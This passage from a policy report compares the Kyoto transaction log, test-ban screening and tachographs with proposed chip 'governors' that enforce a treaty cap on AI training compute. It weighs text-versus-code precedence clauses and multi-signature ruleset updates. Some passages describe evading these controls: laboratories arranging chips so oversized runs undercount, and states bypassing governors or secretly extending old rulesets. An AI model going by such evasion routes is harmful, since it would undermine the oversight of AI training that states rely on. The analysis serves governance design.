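UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005) shows how the secretariat turned legal decisions into code. It numbers the checks and divides them into two groups. The technical checks established that a message came from a genuine registry, was complete and arrived in the right order. The policy checks applied the parties' rules, for instance by confirming that nobody had already cancelled the units and that both countries were eligible to trade. One annex lists the checks with the rules behind them. Another lists each paragraph of the parties' decisions with the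 checks that implement it, so a diplomat could look up how the software would apply a given paragraph.

Before the log began operating, the parties called for consultations on whether its checks conformed to their decisions, and the secretariat wrote the paper for a meeting in Bonn in May 2005. But the checks were slightly out of date, because they came from a draft of November 2004 and did not reflect the decisions the parties had taken at their latest conference.

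Check 91, a typical example, applies a rule meant to stop countries from selling units they would need later. The parties required each country to keep a reserve equal to 90% of its assigned amount or five times its most recent annual emissions, whichever is lower. Suppose a country has an assigned amount of 500 million units and emitted 80 million tonnes in the latest year. The two figures are 450 million and 400 million, so it has to keep 400 million units. If it holds 410 million and tries to sell 15 million, the log reports a discrepancy because the sale would leave it with 395 million.

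The arithmetic is easy because people had already settled the figures. Before the figures became official and passed to the log, expert reviewers examined each country's emissions data, and the protocol's Compliance Committee could correct it. A governor on a chip would have no reviewed figures and would have to produce its own while the computation was running.

### When the log found a discrepancy

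Under a decision by the parties, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), a registry had to terminate any transaction that the log flagged for a discrepancy. The log showed the registry's operators which check had failed so that they could correct the problem and try again. It also sent a record to the secretariat for the country's next review.

The provision makes no exception for a mistaken report. If a bug had led the log to reject a lawful sale, the country would still have had to terminate it. The log's result thus had some legal force of its own, because it created a duty to stop the sale. But it did not settle whether the sale was lawful, and the country could raise that question with the secretariat or in its review.

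The log could not stop a registry from going ahead. If one did, the units involved did not count towards any country's target until the problem had been corrected and the reviewers' questions answered. The country then had 30 days to take any corrective action.

A transfer of this kind also left the registry and the log with different records. The secretariat designed a procedure to find such mismatches:

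1. The systems compare the total number of units of each type.
2. If the totals differ, they compare serial numbers to identify the units concerned.
3. They then compare their histories of transactions to find out which system departed from the technical standards.

The administrator of the faulty system corrected its records by hand and documented the change. If the mismatch remained, the log rejected any later transaction involving the same units, and the matter went to the reviewers and the Compliance Committee. The log's records were not automatically treated as correct, because the transaction histories could show a fault in either system.

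The log ran smoothly in its last full years. UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025) records no terminated transactions and no mismatches in the year to September 2025, with an average completion time of 1.1 seconds. This is weak evidence about how the log handled errors, because trading between countries had already ended and registries tested their own proposals before sending them.

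The same report describes a serious divergence that came from a legal disagreement instead of a bug. The protocol's second period ran from 2013 to 2020, and some countries with targets in the first period had none in the second. The parties could not agree on how these countries should carry over their unused units. Without an agreement, the administrator could not issue the log's final technical standards for the second period. Registry administrators were also unsure when certain temporary units expired. Both problems were still unresolved in October 2025, almost five years after the period ended.

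The administrator asked the parties for guidance instead of choosing a reading and writing it into the code. That was proper, but such a long wait was manageable only because the log had little work left to do. While the parties decide an unresolved case, a governor that meets it has to either run the job or stop it.

On 22 November 2025, at a conference in Belém, Brazil, the parties decided to close the log. In their decision, published in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), they noted that the countries with targets had met them, that transactions were steadily declining and that national registries were expensive to maintain. They set 31 March 2026 as the log's last day of operation and 30 September 2026 as the end of the administrator's role, and asked the secretariat to archive the records. They did not resolve the question about carrying over units.

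Closing the log took planning because other systems depended on it. One registry still had to issue and cancel credits from projects in developing countries, so the secretariat needed to adapt that registry to work without the log. Chips that required regular clearance from a central service would stop working when the service closed, unless a similar arrangement were made before their treaty ended.

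### Screening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, however small. It has not entered into force because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so, but most of its monitoring network already operates. Instruments around the world measure vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

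Software at the centre detects signals, groups those from the same event, and produces lists of events within hours. After human analysts correct the lists, the centre applies screening criteria to set aside events that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear events. One criterion is depth, since many earthquakes happen far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. Another is the relative strength of two kinds of seismic waves, since a shallow earthquake usually sends out stronger waves along the Earth's surface, relative to those through its interior, than an explosion does.

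Under paragraph 18 of the first part of the treaty's Protocol, the centre's products do not prejudice "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". Whether the software screens out an event therefore does not determine whether it was a violation. States can also ask the centre to apply their own screening criteria to the same data, and the results then count as the work of the requesting state.

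North Korea's early nuclear tests showed why this caution was sensible. The 2006 and 2009 tests produced stronger surface waves than expected for explosions of their size. This put them close to the line that separated explosions from earthquakes, and seismologists proposed moving it. The old line risked classifying explosions as earthquakes, which is equivalent to under-blocking by a chip. Governments still identified the tests easily because North Korea announced them and there was plenty of other evidence.

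Once the treaty is in force, a state with suspicions can demand an explanation or request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote for an inspection. So even when the data, the software and the analysts all indicate an explosion, a political body will have to decide what to do. This resembles a verification-based agreement on AI, in which governments draw conclusions from what the governors report.

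The wording would transfer easily to such an agreement but would have much less effect in a ruleset-based one. A treaty could declare that states keep the final judgement about whether a training run is lawful, but that would not restart a run that a chip had already stopped.

### Driving time and the sealed box in the lorry

EU Regulation 561/2006 limits how long lorry drivers can drive and requires them to take regular rest. A UN treaty, the AETR, applies similar rules to many journeys between the EU and its neighbours. To check compliance, both rely on the digital tachograph, a sealed device in the vehicle that records what the driver is doing.

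A tachograph classifies each minute of a lorry driver's time as driving, rest or other work, and software can then apply the legal limits to the record. The tachograph does not stop the lorry when the driver reaches a limit. Müller and Joosten (2023) point out in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* that two months of records form a sequence of 87,840 entries. They aim for a general method to decide whether any such record is legal under any such law.

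The regulation seems well suited to software because it is mostly about numbers. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, tested this on one short provision, Article 6(1), which limits daily driving to nine hours but allows up to ten hours twice a week. The researchers, who include logicians and lawyers, translated it into Gallina, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Their version accepts a week if no day has more than ten hours of driving and at most two days have more than nine. They compared the legal text with this formal specification, not with the code in any real tachograph, so they found choices that a programmer has to make rather than bugs in a particular device.

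The most serious problem is a shift that starts on Sunday and ends on Monday. The regulation defines a week as running from the start of Monday to the end of Sunday, but it defines daily driving as the driving between one rest period and the next. One "day" of driving can therefore fall in two weeks, and the regulation does not specify which week it belongs to.

Suppose a driver has two ten-hour days in one week, one in the next, and a ten-hour shift that runs past midnight from the first week into the second. No other rule is at issue.

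| The shift counts towards | Long days in week 1 | Long days in week 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The week in which it starts | 3 | 1 | Breach |
| The week in which it ends | 2 | 2 | Lawful |

Two careful programmers could therefore write programs that disagree about the same driver without either making a mistake. A more generous program could try both options and accept the record if either one worked. But if the Sunday shift counted towards the second week, that week would already have its two long days. Another long shift across midnight at the end of that week would then have to count towards the third week, and so on. Whether the first driver's Sunday shift was lawful could depend on how much they drove weeks later.

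The regulation relies on Coordinated Universal Time, which timekeepers occasionally adjust by a second to match the Earth's rotation. If they removed the last second of a Sunday, that Sunday would never reach 24.00. A program that took the definition of a week literally might then let the week run for 14 days, until the next Sunday that reached 24.00. Any person would dismiss this reading, but Guintchev and colleagues object to leaving even this conclusion to a programmer. The definition of daily driving also requires a daily rest before or after the driving. Under a strict reading, a driver who goes from one weekly rest to the next without a daily rest has done no daily driving.

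*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) calls such problems "mathematical mischiefs" and traces them to mismatches between legal, everyday and formal language. They arose even though the regulation explicitly defines terms like "driving time" and "week". There would be much less initial agreement on the meaning of an AI treaty term like "used to train a model".

Under one of those definitions, driving time is the driving that the tachograph records, or that the driver notes by hand where the rules require it. If a faulty device misses half an hour, then on a literal reading the driver has legally driven half an hour less. A court might well consider other evidence, especially if somebody had tampered with the device. An AI treaty would also tie the legal quantity to its measurement if it defined "operations" as the operations a governor records, and a bug that lost part of the count would then arguably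 raise the legal limit.

Disputes about driving time go to ordinary courts. Guintchev and colleagues cite a French case from 2017 and German and Spanish ones from 2019. But drivers may find it hard to argue their side, because the published regulation does not show how the software resolves an ambiguity, and the programmer's reasons for a choice may not be on record anywhere. If a private company wrote the program, it is also unclear whether the company or the public authority should have made the choice. The regulation sets out no procedure for making or publicising such choices.

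Adopting a formal version of the rules as the law could remove ambiguity, but the formulas might not express what the lawmakers had agreed. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) translates three of the driving rules into formulas and suggests that an extended set of them could be the regulation itself. Its formula for daily driving, a simplified example, checks that no day exceeds ten hours but omits the nine-hour rule. If lawmakers adopted that formula as it stands, drivers could lawfully drive ten hours every day.

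### Which regime is most like a chip that blocks?

| | Radio Regulations | Kyoto transaction log | Test-ban treaty | Tachographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the text limits | Interference with geostationary satellites | Countries' emissions and their trade in units | All nuclear explosions | Drivers' hours |
| What the software computes | Simulated interference over time | Whether a transaction passes the coded checks | Which events look non-nuclear | A record of activity, to which other software can apply the limits |
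| Effect of the result | Supports a finding that can cost an operator its filing date | The registry had to terminate a rejected transaction | Advice to states | Evidence of a breach |
| Who can correct it | The Bureau, the Radio Regulations Board or a conference | Administrators, reviewers or the Compliance Committee | Analysts at the centre, with the final judgement left to states | Public authorities or courts |
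| Recorded divergence | Constellations that the software cannot model | No agreed rule for carrying over some units | North Korean tests close to the screening line | Shifts that fall in two weeks |

The Kyoto log comes closest to a chip that blocks computations. Like a governor with a ruleset, it checked each action before anyone could properly complete it, and the parties had agreed to stop if a check failed. The tachograph looks more like a governor, since it is a sealed device held by the people it monitors, but it does not stop the lorry.

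The comparison with the log is limited because the log did not stop anything itself. It sent its refusal to a registry that the country controlled. A government that was sure the log was wrong could order its registry to proceed and defend the decision later, at the risk that its units would not count. A governor would leave no such option, because it controls the chip directly. None of the four regimes combines software that physically stops an activity with a rule that makes its result final, so they don't show how states would behave under either.

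The log's task was also easier, because it compared serial numbers and official totals, while a governor would have to infer from signals on a chip whether a job is training at all. The satellite software is a better guide here because it models a complicated activity whose design keeps changing, and its developers have spent years trying to catch up with the changes.

Delays also did little harm under the log, because a country whose sale failed a check could correct the message and resend it, and its units would be worth much the same the next day. If a laboratory's training run stops by mistake, however, thousands of chips may stand idle.

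## Should a treaty make the code authoritative?

States can override the default rules for conflicts between text and code by adding a precedence clause, which specifies the version that prevails. Some will be tempted to choose the code, because software applies a rule the same way every time and officials cannot negotiate exceptions with it. But a clause that puts the code first also gives its bugs legal force, and the states still have to agree on which code they mean.

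### From "code regulates" to "code prevails"

In 1998 the law professor Joel Reidenberg argued that the technical design of computer networks imposes rules on their users. He called these rules *lex informatica*, after the *lex mercatoria*, the customary law of medieval merchants. Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous a year later in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, which counts software among the forces that regulate behaviour, alongside law, social norms and markets. Lessig meant this partly as a warning, because private companies could write such rules without a legislature's approval.

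Ethereum's smart contracts popularised the stronger version of "code is law", under which the code prevails in a dispute. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) credits that principle to Lessig, but Lessig's observation was about code's practical effect and does not support a claim about its legal force. The states decide whether a treaty's code should have legal force, and they need reasons for their choice.

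### The case for putting the code first

Negotiators can test code before anyone signs, whereas treaty language often gets its first serious test in a dispute, when each side already wants a particular answer. If negotiators put a thousand hypothetical training runs through the ruleset and discovered that it stops distillation, for example, they could still change it. Bernauer and Eisenberg (2022), in *EIGER*, make a similar case for regulation in general. They imagine governments publishing rules in both prose and code, with a set of test cases, so that people could ask "what if" questions and see how an amendment changes the answers.

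A single program would also treat states alike. Bernauer and Eisenberg's main example is a set of model rules against tax avoidance by multinational companies, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published as 70 pages of dense prose. Each country writes the rules into its own law, and the results vary with its courts, tax code and accounting standards. Governors that all ran the same signed file would produce the same output from the same inputs, though the inputs could still differ because laboratories connect their chips in different ways.

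Smaller states may care most about whether the code would restrain powerful ones. A powerful government can adopt a convenient reading of a treaty and hold to it for years, as the United States did with tear gas. If the code prevailed, that government would have to persuade the other approvers to sign a new ruleset to put its reading into effect. But this protects smaller states only if they can inspect the code as well as the powerful state can. Otherwise the advantage would shift from governments with the best lawyers to those with the best engineers, which may be the same governments.

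Writing code can also expose ambiguities that drafters would otherwise miss. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes the work of Layman Allen, an American scholar who from the 1950s urged lawmakers to draft with symbolic logic. Allen found that even "unless" had two possible meanings in a patent statute. The same problem would arise in an article that forbids training above 10²⁶ operations "unless the model has passed the agreed safety tests". The article clearly forbids such training for an untested model, but it could either guarantee that a tested model is allowed or leave room for another article to forbid it. A programmer has to choose between these readings, and the simplest code permits every tested model because it blocks only untested ones.

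Ambiguities like this cause less trouble in practice than in theory. Allen counted eight possible readings of one section of an American sales law, but courts tended to adopt only one because the rest of the statute provided enough context.

### The case against

Ma and Wilson note that uncertainty about what a sentence's words mean is often intended, whereas uncertainty about its structure is often accidental. Two governments that cannot agree on whether discarded synthetic data counts might settle for the phrase "used to train a model" and sign anyway. If the code prevails, they have to resolve the point first, or the programmers will resolve it for them. Crafa warns against leaving such choices to programmers, because coded rules are always more specific than the legal provisions behind them and engineers can build in their own interpretation.

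Many of the people who ratify a treaty would also be unable to read its code. Bernauer and Eisenberg offer a partial solution, in which a software engineer writes the rules and an expert in the subject reads and checks them. Most of the code looks like spreadsheet formulas. A small user study suggested that this works, but the participants were consultants working on business regulations, with the engineers beside them. Governor firmware also has to handle encryption and messages between thousands of chips, and few legislators could check that with any amount of help. States could keep the legal rules in a separate, readable file, though the chip would still run a binary.

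The most serious objection is that bugs would become law. If the double-counting error were authoritative, the legal cap would fall whenever chips exchanged data, which no state wanted. If the counter instead missed some work, a laboratory that discovered the gap would have a lawful way past the cap and a reason to keep it secret. Its government would give up a legal right by signing the repair, and could ask for something in return. If the treaty's text prevailed over the code, the laboratory would risk a breach by using the gap.

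A clause making the code authoritative may provide less certainty than it seems to, because states would probably abandon it if a bug threatened their security, much as Ethereum's users did after The DAO was hacked.

### Which code counts?

The legal scholar Grimmelmann (2019) argues in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* that code hides ambiguity without removing it, whereas supporters of smart contracts often argue that code has only one meaning. A program's symbols have no meaning until people agree on how a computer should interpret them, and people can change that agreement.

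His examples come from Python. In version 2.7.15, the expression 3/2 gives 1, because dividing two whole numbers discards the remainder. In version 3.7.1 it gives 1.5. If a treaty counted low-precision operations at half weight and a programmer wrote that weight as 1/2, the newer version would give 0.5, but the older one would give 0 and leave all the low-precision work out of the count. Governors almost certainly wouldn't run Python, but other languages also discard the remainder when dividing whole numbers.

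On this view, every clause that puts the code first depends on an earlier agreement about what the code is. The DAO's clause lost its single meaning when the fork produced two ledgers. Grimmelmann argues that such breaks can be worse than the ordinary vagueness of words, because a blockchain's users can change what its programs do overnight, while the meaning of a word drifts slowly and most speakers still share it.

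A program also needs a source of information about the world. A smart contract that pays for a car cannot detect whether the seller has delivered it, so it relies on an "oracle", a person or data feed that reports the delivery. In doubtful cases, the oracle in effect decides what "delivered" means. A governor that classifies a job as training based on its memory use and message traffic likewise decides what "training" means.

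The best reply starts from Grimmelmann's concession that a program with a fixed implementation is far more definite than a typical phrase in ordinary language. A treaty could fix the implementation by naming the source file, the compiler version and the model of the governor. It could also print the binary's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. States are a small group with formal procedures for approving changes, so they are much less likely than a blockchain's users to split by accident over which version is the real one. Grimmelmann also accepts that smart contracts can be useful without being perfectly unambiguous. Written contracts are ambiguous too, and people have relied on them for thousands of years.

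This reply largely answers the objection about versions, but it adds administrative work. Each new generation of chips might need its own binary, and so might each bloc's governors, so "the code" would be a set of files that could differ. A hash cannot resolve the objection about oracles, because it identifies the program that classified a job as training but doesn't show that the job was what the states meant by "training".

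### Five precedence clauses

States can do more than rank text above code or code above text. The five clauses below are written for a treaty in which Article 4 contains the cap on training, Annex B contains the specification and Annex C contains the source code.

**The text prevails.** "If the ruleset conflicts with this Treaty, the text of this Treaty prevails."

The European Union's Data Act comes close to this approach for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, Article 36 requires such a program to be consistent with the terms of the agreement it executes, and the seller must assess the program and declare that it conforms. A recital reproduced by DATUREX (2023) adds that using smart contracts does not affect ordinary contract and consumer law. These provisions make the agreement the standard for checking the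 code, though they do not explicitly rank one above the other.

The Data Act has applied since September 2025, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but the European Commission has since proposed deleting Article 36. The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons: there were no harmonised standards, terms such as "consistency with contractual terms" were not clearly defined, and the duty to include a way of stopping the program may be impossible to meet on a ledger that nobody can alter. The draft opinion opposes the deletion because it would remove safeguards that keep such programs secure and controllable.

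The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of May 2026, kept the deletion. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the wider package. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. Article 36 remains law until the Council and Parliament agree. The Commission's complaint would also apply to chips, because a duty to keep code consistent with a text achieves little if nobody has worked out how to check that consistency.

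*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is meant to govern AI agents that act for companies. The proposal treats the moment when an agent acts separately from any later dispute. A software component checks each agent's actions against a contract written partly in words and partly in code. For example, the words might require the agent to act "as a good agent", while the code might require it to call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

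In AULA, the code determines whether a purchase goes through at that moment but does not define a good agent. In any later dispute, the words prevail by default. The words also govern if the companies' software does not conform to the shared standard, in which case the system compares both sides' records afterwards. This arrangement would suit a treaty under which rival blocs build their own governors. But AULA is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions.

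**The code prevails.** "A computation complies with Article 4 if, and only if, the ruleset in force permits it."

The AULA approach lets companies choose this rule for a contract. American tax law does something similar with the clean hydrogen credit that Congress created in 2022. The credit depends on how much greenhouse gas a producer's method emits, and the statute requires producers to measure this with the latest version of GREET, a computer model from Argonne National Laboratory, or an official successor. A mistake in the model could change a producer's credit. But GREET supplies only one number, and the statute still sets the thresholds in words. The US government can also replace the model without asking the producers, whereas states in a treaty would need each other's signatures.

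A treaty could treat both versions as authentic with a clause such as this: "The text of this Treaty and the source code in Annex C are equally authentic, and an interpreter shall adopt the meaning that best reconciles them."

The closest existing practice is writing a treaty in several languages. Translators try to express the same meaning in each language, and this clause would require programmers to do the same in code. Blycha and colleagues reject this method for drafting contracts because standards such as "reasonable" are hard to translate into fixed rules. A numerical cap is better suited to it, but the cap still depends on the meaning of the word "training". An article that required "reasonable precautions" against theft of a model would be no easier to code than their examples.

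A treaty could let the code create a presumption of compliance: "The Parties shall presume that a computation which the ruleset permits complies with Article 4, unless a Party proves otherwise."

EU product law works similarly. If a product meets an official European standard, regulators presume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Official interpretations of Korean law have a comparable status, though without a formal presumption. The administration generally follows them, but they do not bind the courts. The presumption drafted here applies only to computations that the chips allow. If it also covered blocked computations, a laboratory would have to prove its innocence whenever a governor stopped its work.

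**The specification prevails.** "If the specification in Annex B conflicts with Article 4 or with the ruleset, the specification prevails."

A treaty could make a formal specification authoritative, much like the suggestion that logical formulas could replace the EU's prose rules on driving time. A formal specification, written in mathematical notation, is as precise as a program but usually much shorter, and it can leave out matters such as encryption and memory management. More lawyers could learn to read a specification than firmware, though probably few legislators could.

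### How the clauses handle two errors

The cap is 10²⁶ operations in both cases below. In the under-blocking case, the treaty, properly read, counts discarded synthetic data. A laboratory arranges its chips so that a run of 1.06×10²⁶ operations registers as 9.7×10²⁵, so the governors allow it. In the over-blocking case, the double-counting bug stops a run of only 9×10²⁵ operations.

| Clause | Is the run that the chips allowed lawful? | Is the run that the chips stopped lawful? |
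|---|---|---|
| Text prevails | No | Yes |
| Code prevails | Yes | No |
| Both authentic | Probably not, if the treaty's purpose is to limit dangerous training | Probably, because no meaning of "operation" counts the same work twice |
| Presumption | Yes, until another state proves that it exceeded the cap | Yes, because the presumption does not cover blocked runs |
| Specification prevails | Only if the specification leaves out this discarded data | Yes, if the specification counts each operation once |

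The clauses change only these legal results, not what the chips do.

A clause that puts the text first gives the right answer in both cases, while one that puts the code first gets both wrong. But the test favours the text, since a divergence is by definition a departure from it. A text-first clause also has drawbacks that these cases don't show. A state that installed the approved ruleset and trusted it may find out years later that it hosted a forbidden run. It may also have to defend itself against a reading of "used to train" that nobody mentioned when the states signed the code.

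The presumption deals with that problem without making bugs lawful. A state that follows the approved code can rely on it until someone shows that the result is wrong. That may be hard to show, because the evidence of the discarded data is in the laboratory's own records, which the other states may never see. The presumption therefore has to come with a duty to keep logs and open them to inspectors. Otherwise it would be almost as generous as a clause that puts the code first. The treaty would also have to settle whether proof of an error makes past runs unlawful or only future ones. One reasonable compromise is to protect past runs unless the state or its laboratory knew about the error. In the example, this would not protect a laboratory that had arranged its chips to exploit the gap.

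Making the text and the code equally authentic gives the least predictable results. No reading of the text fits the counter's inconsistent totals, so the outcome would depend on how the tribunal understood the treaty's purpose, and the parties might have to wait years to find out.

A specification handles the double-counting bug well because it can state in one line that each operation counts once, but the specification may itself contain a mistake. If the engineers had copied the counter's method into Annex B, the laboratory's arrangement would be lawful even though the diplomats had meant to forbid it. This clause therefore makes sense mainly for terms the states have deliberately left to the specification, such as how to treat repeated calculations, and is much riskier for the cap as a whole.

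Judging by these two cases, the best choice is to let the treaty text prevail and add a presumption in favor of states that ran the approved code in good faith. This gives up some certainty, so a government that fears clever reinterpretation by a stronger rival more than it fears bugs could reasonably prefer a specification, or even the code.

### What side-by-side code and shared tests can catch

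The choice of clause matters less if text and code rarely diverge. Governments have tried to keep the two consistent through "rules as code", the practice of writing legal rules in a form that computers can run. Researchers wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986. New Zealand began its Better Rules programme in 2018, and in 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code. According to Blycha and colleagues, most of this work is still at the pilot stage, and it concentrates on prescriptive rules such as who qualifies for a benefit or how much tax is due.

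The French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a language in which programmers write each passage of code next to the legal provision that it carries out. Lawyers can then compare the two. If a treaty were coded this way, it would be easy to spot any code or article that lacks a counterpart. A lawyer who saw the three-month wait for outside data, for example, would ask where the states had agreed to it. The double-counting bug would be much easier to miss, because a line that adds one chip's total to another's looks sensible next to the word "operations".

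Test cases are better at catching that kind of error. A test that sent data from one group of chips to another and back would expose it. Testers could also enter the same work twice, divided differently among the chips, and require the two totals to match, without always needing to know the correct total. Petrie and Aarne's counter would fail this test on discarded data, so the states would learn of the problem even if they still disagreed about whether the data should count.

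*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reviews the findings of such comparisons. A Catala program matched the official French simulator for family benefits and revealed a rule that OpenFisca, another rules-as-code system, had left out. But researchers who coded French housing benefits discovered many small choices of interpretation through legal analysis and interviews rather than by comparing outputs. In Australia, legally trained people who coded the same copyright statute produced different results unless they had first agreed on its key terms.

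A program can pass every shared test and still be wrong if the same person reads the law, writes the program and supplies the expected answers. To examine this weakness, Bae wrote a program to decide whether a company legally counted as a small or medium enterprise under Korean law on a given date. Bae then checked it against 10,901 annual disclosures in which listed companies had stated their own status.

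The program's answers initially agreed with companies' disclosures 83% to 86% of the time. Agreement rose to between 89% and 90% when the program included a transitional provision that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. Another part of that provision had two plausible readings, which gave different answers in 189 cases. The disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. Testing the program against answers Bae had written from the same reading would have shown no disagreement. The disclosures are an imperfect guide to the law because they record what companies did, and some companies may have misunderstood it.

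The transitional provision matters for chips because a training run can last longer than the three-month life of its firmware, so it may begin under one ruleset and end under another. Blycha and colleagues point out that a legal record therefore needs both the date on which a rule applied to the act and the date of the version in force when someone checked it. A test suite for a treaty should include runs that span a change in the cap.

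A new treaty would have no past decisions to test the code against. The best substitute is probably to have people from rival states write the expected answers to test cases from the treaty text alone. If their answers differ, they have found an ambiguity before it can stop a real training run. States could then attach the agreed cases to the treaty as an annex. A legislator who cannot read code could still understand a case such as "The laboratory generates 100 samples and trains on 10, and the work on all 100 counts." The annex would also help a tribunal interpret the treaty text.

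Tests cover only the situations someone has thought of. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input. But as Grimmelmann emphasises, it cannot check the specification itself against the outside world. Engineers might prove that a ruleset never counts the same operation twice, however a laboratory connects its chips. But if the specification wrongly leaves out discarded data, they could prove that the ruleset matches the specification and the ruleset would still leave that data out.

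## Who decides what the rule means, and how does that decision reach the chips?

A treaty can give a court, a council or a panel of experts the power to decide what its words mean, but their decisions don't change the chips by themselves. A governor applies its current ruleset until enough approvers (the states or blocs whose signatures can change it) sign a new one. A state with a veto can therefore keep a ruling it dislikes from taking effect on the chips by declining to sign.

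### From a ruling to a signed file

Suppose an interpretive body rules that discarded synthetic data counts towards a cap of 10²⁶ operations. Several things have to happen before any chip counts it:

1. Engineers amend the specification to say how governors should count discarded data.
2. Programmers change the code, and testers run it against the agreed cases.
3. Each approver checks that the binary matches the new source code.
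4. Enough approvers sign the binary.
5. Data centres install it.

A government that accepts the ruling in public can still hold up the first four steps.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the governor stores the approvers' public keys, which can verify a signature but not create one, and the number of signatures required, k. When an operator loads a new file, the governor computes the file's hash and checks each signature against it. It counts one valid signature per listed approver and accepts the file if the total reaches k. With five approvers and k set at four, any two can block a change by refusing to sign. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme for machine-enforced rules, in which any M of N authorised people must sign, and suggests a parliamentary majority as one use. Neither scheme provides for a court's judgment.

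The number of signatures required can depend on the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for an update to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within an agreed range. An update could also change who the approvers are or how many must sign. States would want to protect that kind of update most carefully, because a majority that controlled it could remove everyone else's veto.

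For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie recommend requiring every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a set period, which the governor tracks with its own clock. The period might be one month for the earliest versions, when bugs are likely, and three months for later ones. When a ruleset expires, the chip locks or falls back on a baseline ruleset that permits only limited work. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset. Without that option, any approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next ruleset.

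If one signature is enough to extend a ruleset, a state could publicly approve a stricter one and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that a newer ruleset existed. Proving that the state had signed no other files would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each key inside a governor that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't produce two conflicting files, but they leave the details to further research.

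The lifetime also limits how quickly a correction can take effect, since an operator with three months left on the old ruleset can wait three months before installing the new one. Petrie and Aarne describe a faster method, in which chips need new licences regularly and each licence names the oldest version it allows. Weekly licences would cut the delay to about a week. But states could withhold licences too, so the treaty would also need rules for signing them.

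### Three approvers and a faulty ruleset

Aarne and Petrie do not analyze what the other states could do if one state exploited a flaw and refused to sign the repair, so what follows is this report's own inference from their signature rules.

States A, B and C are the approvers. A new ruleset needs all three signatures, and extending the current one needs two. The current ruleset has a bug that undercounts work on a kind of network that only A's laboratories use, so a run of 1.5×10²⁶ operations there is counted as less than the cap of 10²⁶. The interpretive body rules that such runs are unlawful. B and C sign a patch, but A refuses. The current ruleset will expire in 30 days.

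B and C can extend the faulty ruleset, which keeps their own chips running but lets A continue oversized training runs for another three months. Or they can let it expire, which locks every chip, including theirs.

A made-up example shows why they would probably extend it. Suppose A gains 3 from each month with the bug, B and C each lose 2, and every state loses 10 from each month of lock-down. If A gives in after one month of lock-down, B has lost 10 to end a loss of 2 a month, which is worthwhile only if the bug would otherwise have lasted more than five months. A would lose more in that month than it gains from the bug in three, so it should sign at once if it believes the threat. But A can also work out that B loses only 6 from a three-month extension. That looks better to B than a month of lock-down every time the choice comes up, even though B would lose 24 over four extensions in a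 row.

A can also try to win over just one of the other two, because it needs only one of them to sign an extension. If A offers C computing time worth 7, C more than recovers its loss of 6 and has a good reason to sign, and B can't stop them.

The threat of a lock-down fails completely if state A has found a way to bypass its governors. A's chips would then keep running after the ruleset expired, while its rivals' chips locked. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a state could increase its advantage by refusing to sign anything.

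Suppose instead that the bug stops lawful work, and only in B's data centres. B has a ruling in its favour, but its chips sit idle and A and C can keep extending the ruleset without its consent. If extensions needed all three signatures, B could threaten to let the ruleset expire, which would shut down everyone's chips. The threat would be credible because B would lose little, with its own chips already idle. But the same rule would let A shut down everyone's chips over an unrelated quarrel.

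The outcome depends on how many signatures the treaty requires. The table shows this for the bug that favours A, assuming that B and C support the patch.

| Signatures for the patch | Signatures for an extension | What happens if A refuses the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | A extends the faulty ruleset by itself |
| 3 | 2 | B and C can force a lock-down if they stay united |
| 3 | 3 | B or C can force a lock-down alone, and so can A |
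| 2 | 1 | B and C install the patch, but A keeps extending the old ruleset on its own chips |
| 2 | 2 | The patch replaces the old ruleset everywhere once that expires, unless B or C helps A extend it |
| 2 | 3 | The patch replaces the old ruleset everywhere once that expires, unless both B and C help A extend it |

The pattern holds for larger groups. Let n be the number of approvers, k the signatures needed for a patch and e the signatures needed for an extension. If k approvers sign the patch and none of them also signs an extension, at most n − k are left to keep the old ruleset alive. The patch therefore reaches every working chip if

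e > n − k

With seven approvers and five signatures for a patch, up to two states might hold out, so an extension should need at least three.

The formula doesn't help under unanimity, because k equals n and a single refusal stops the patch. Aarne and Petrie still expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, other states could collude against a state by approving a ruleset that slows the type of chip that state mostly uses. A state that can't predict whether it will be in the majority might accept that risk.

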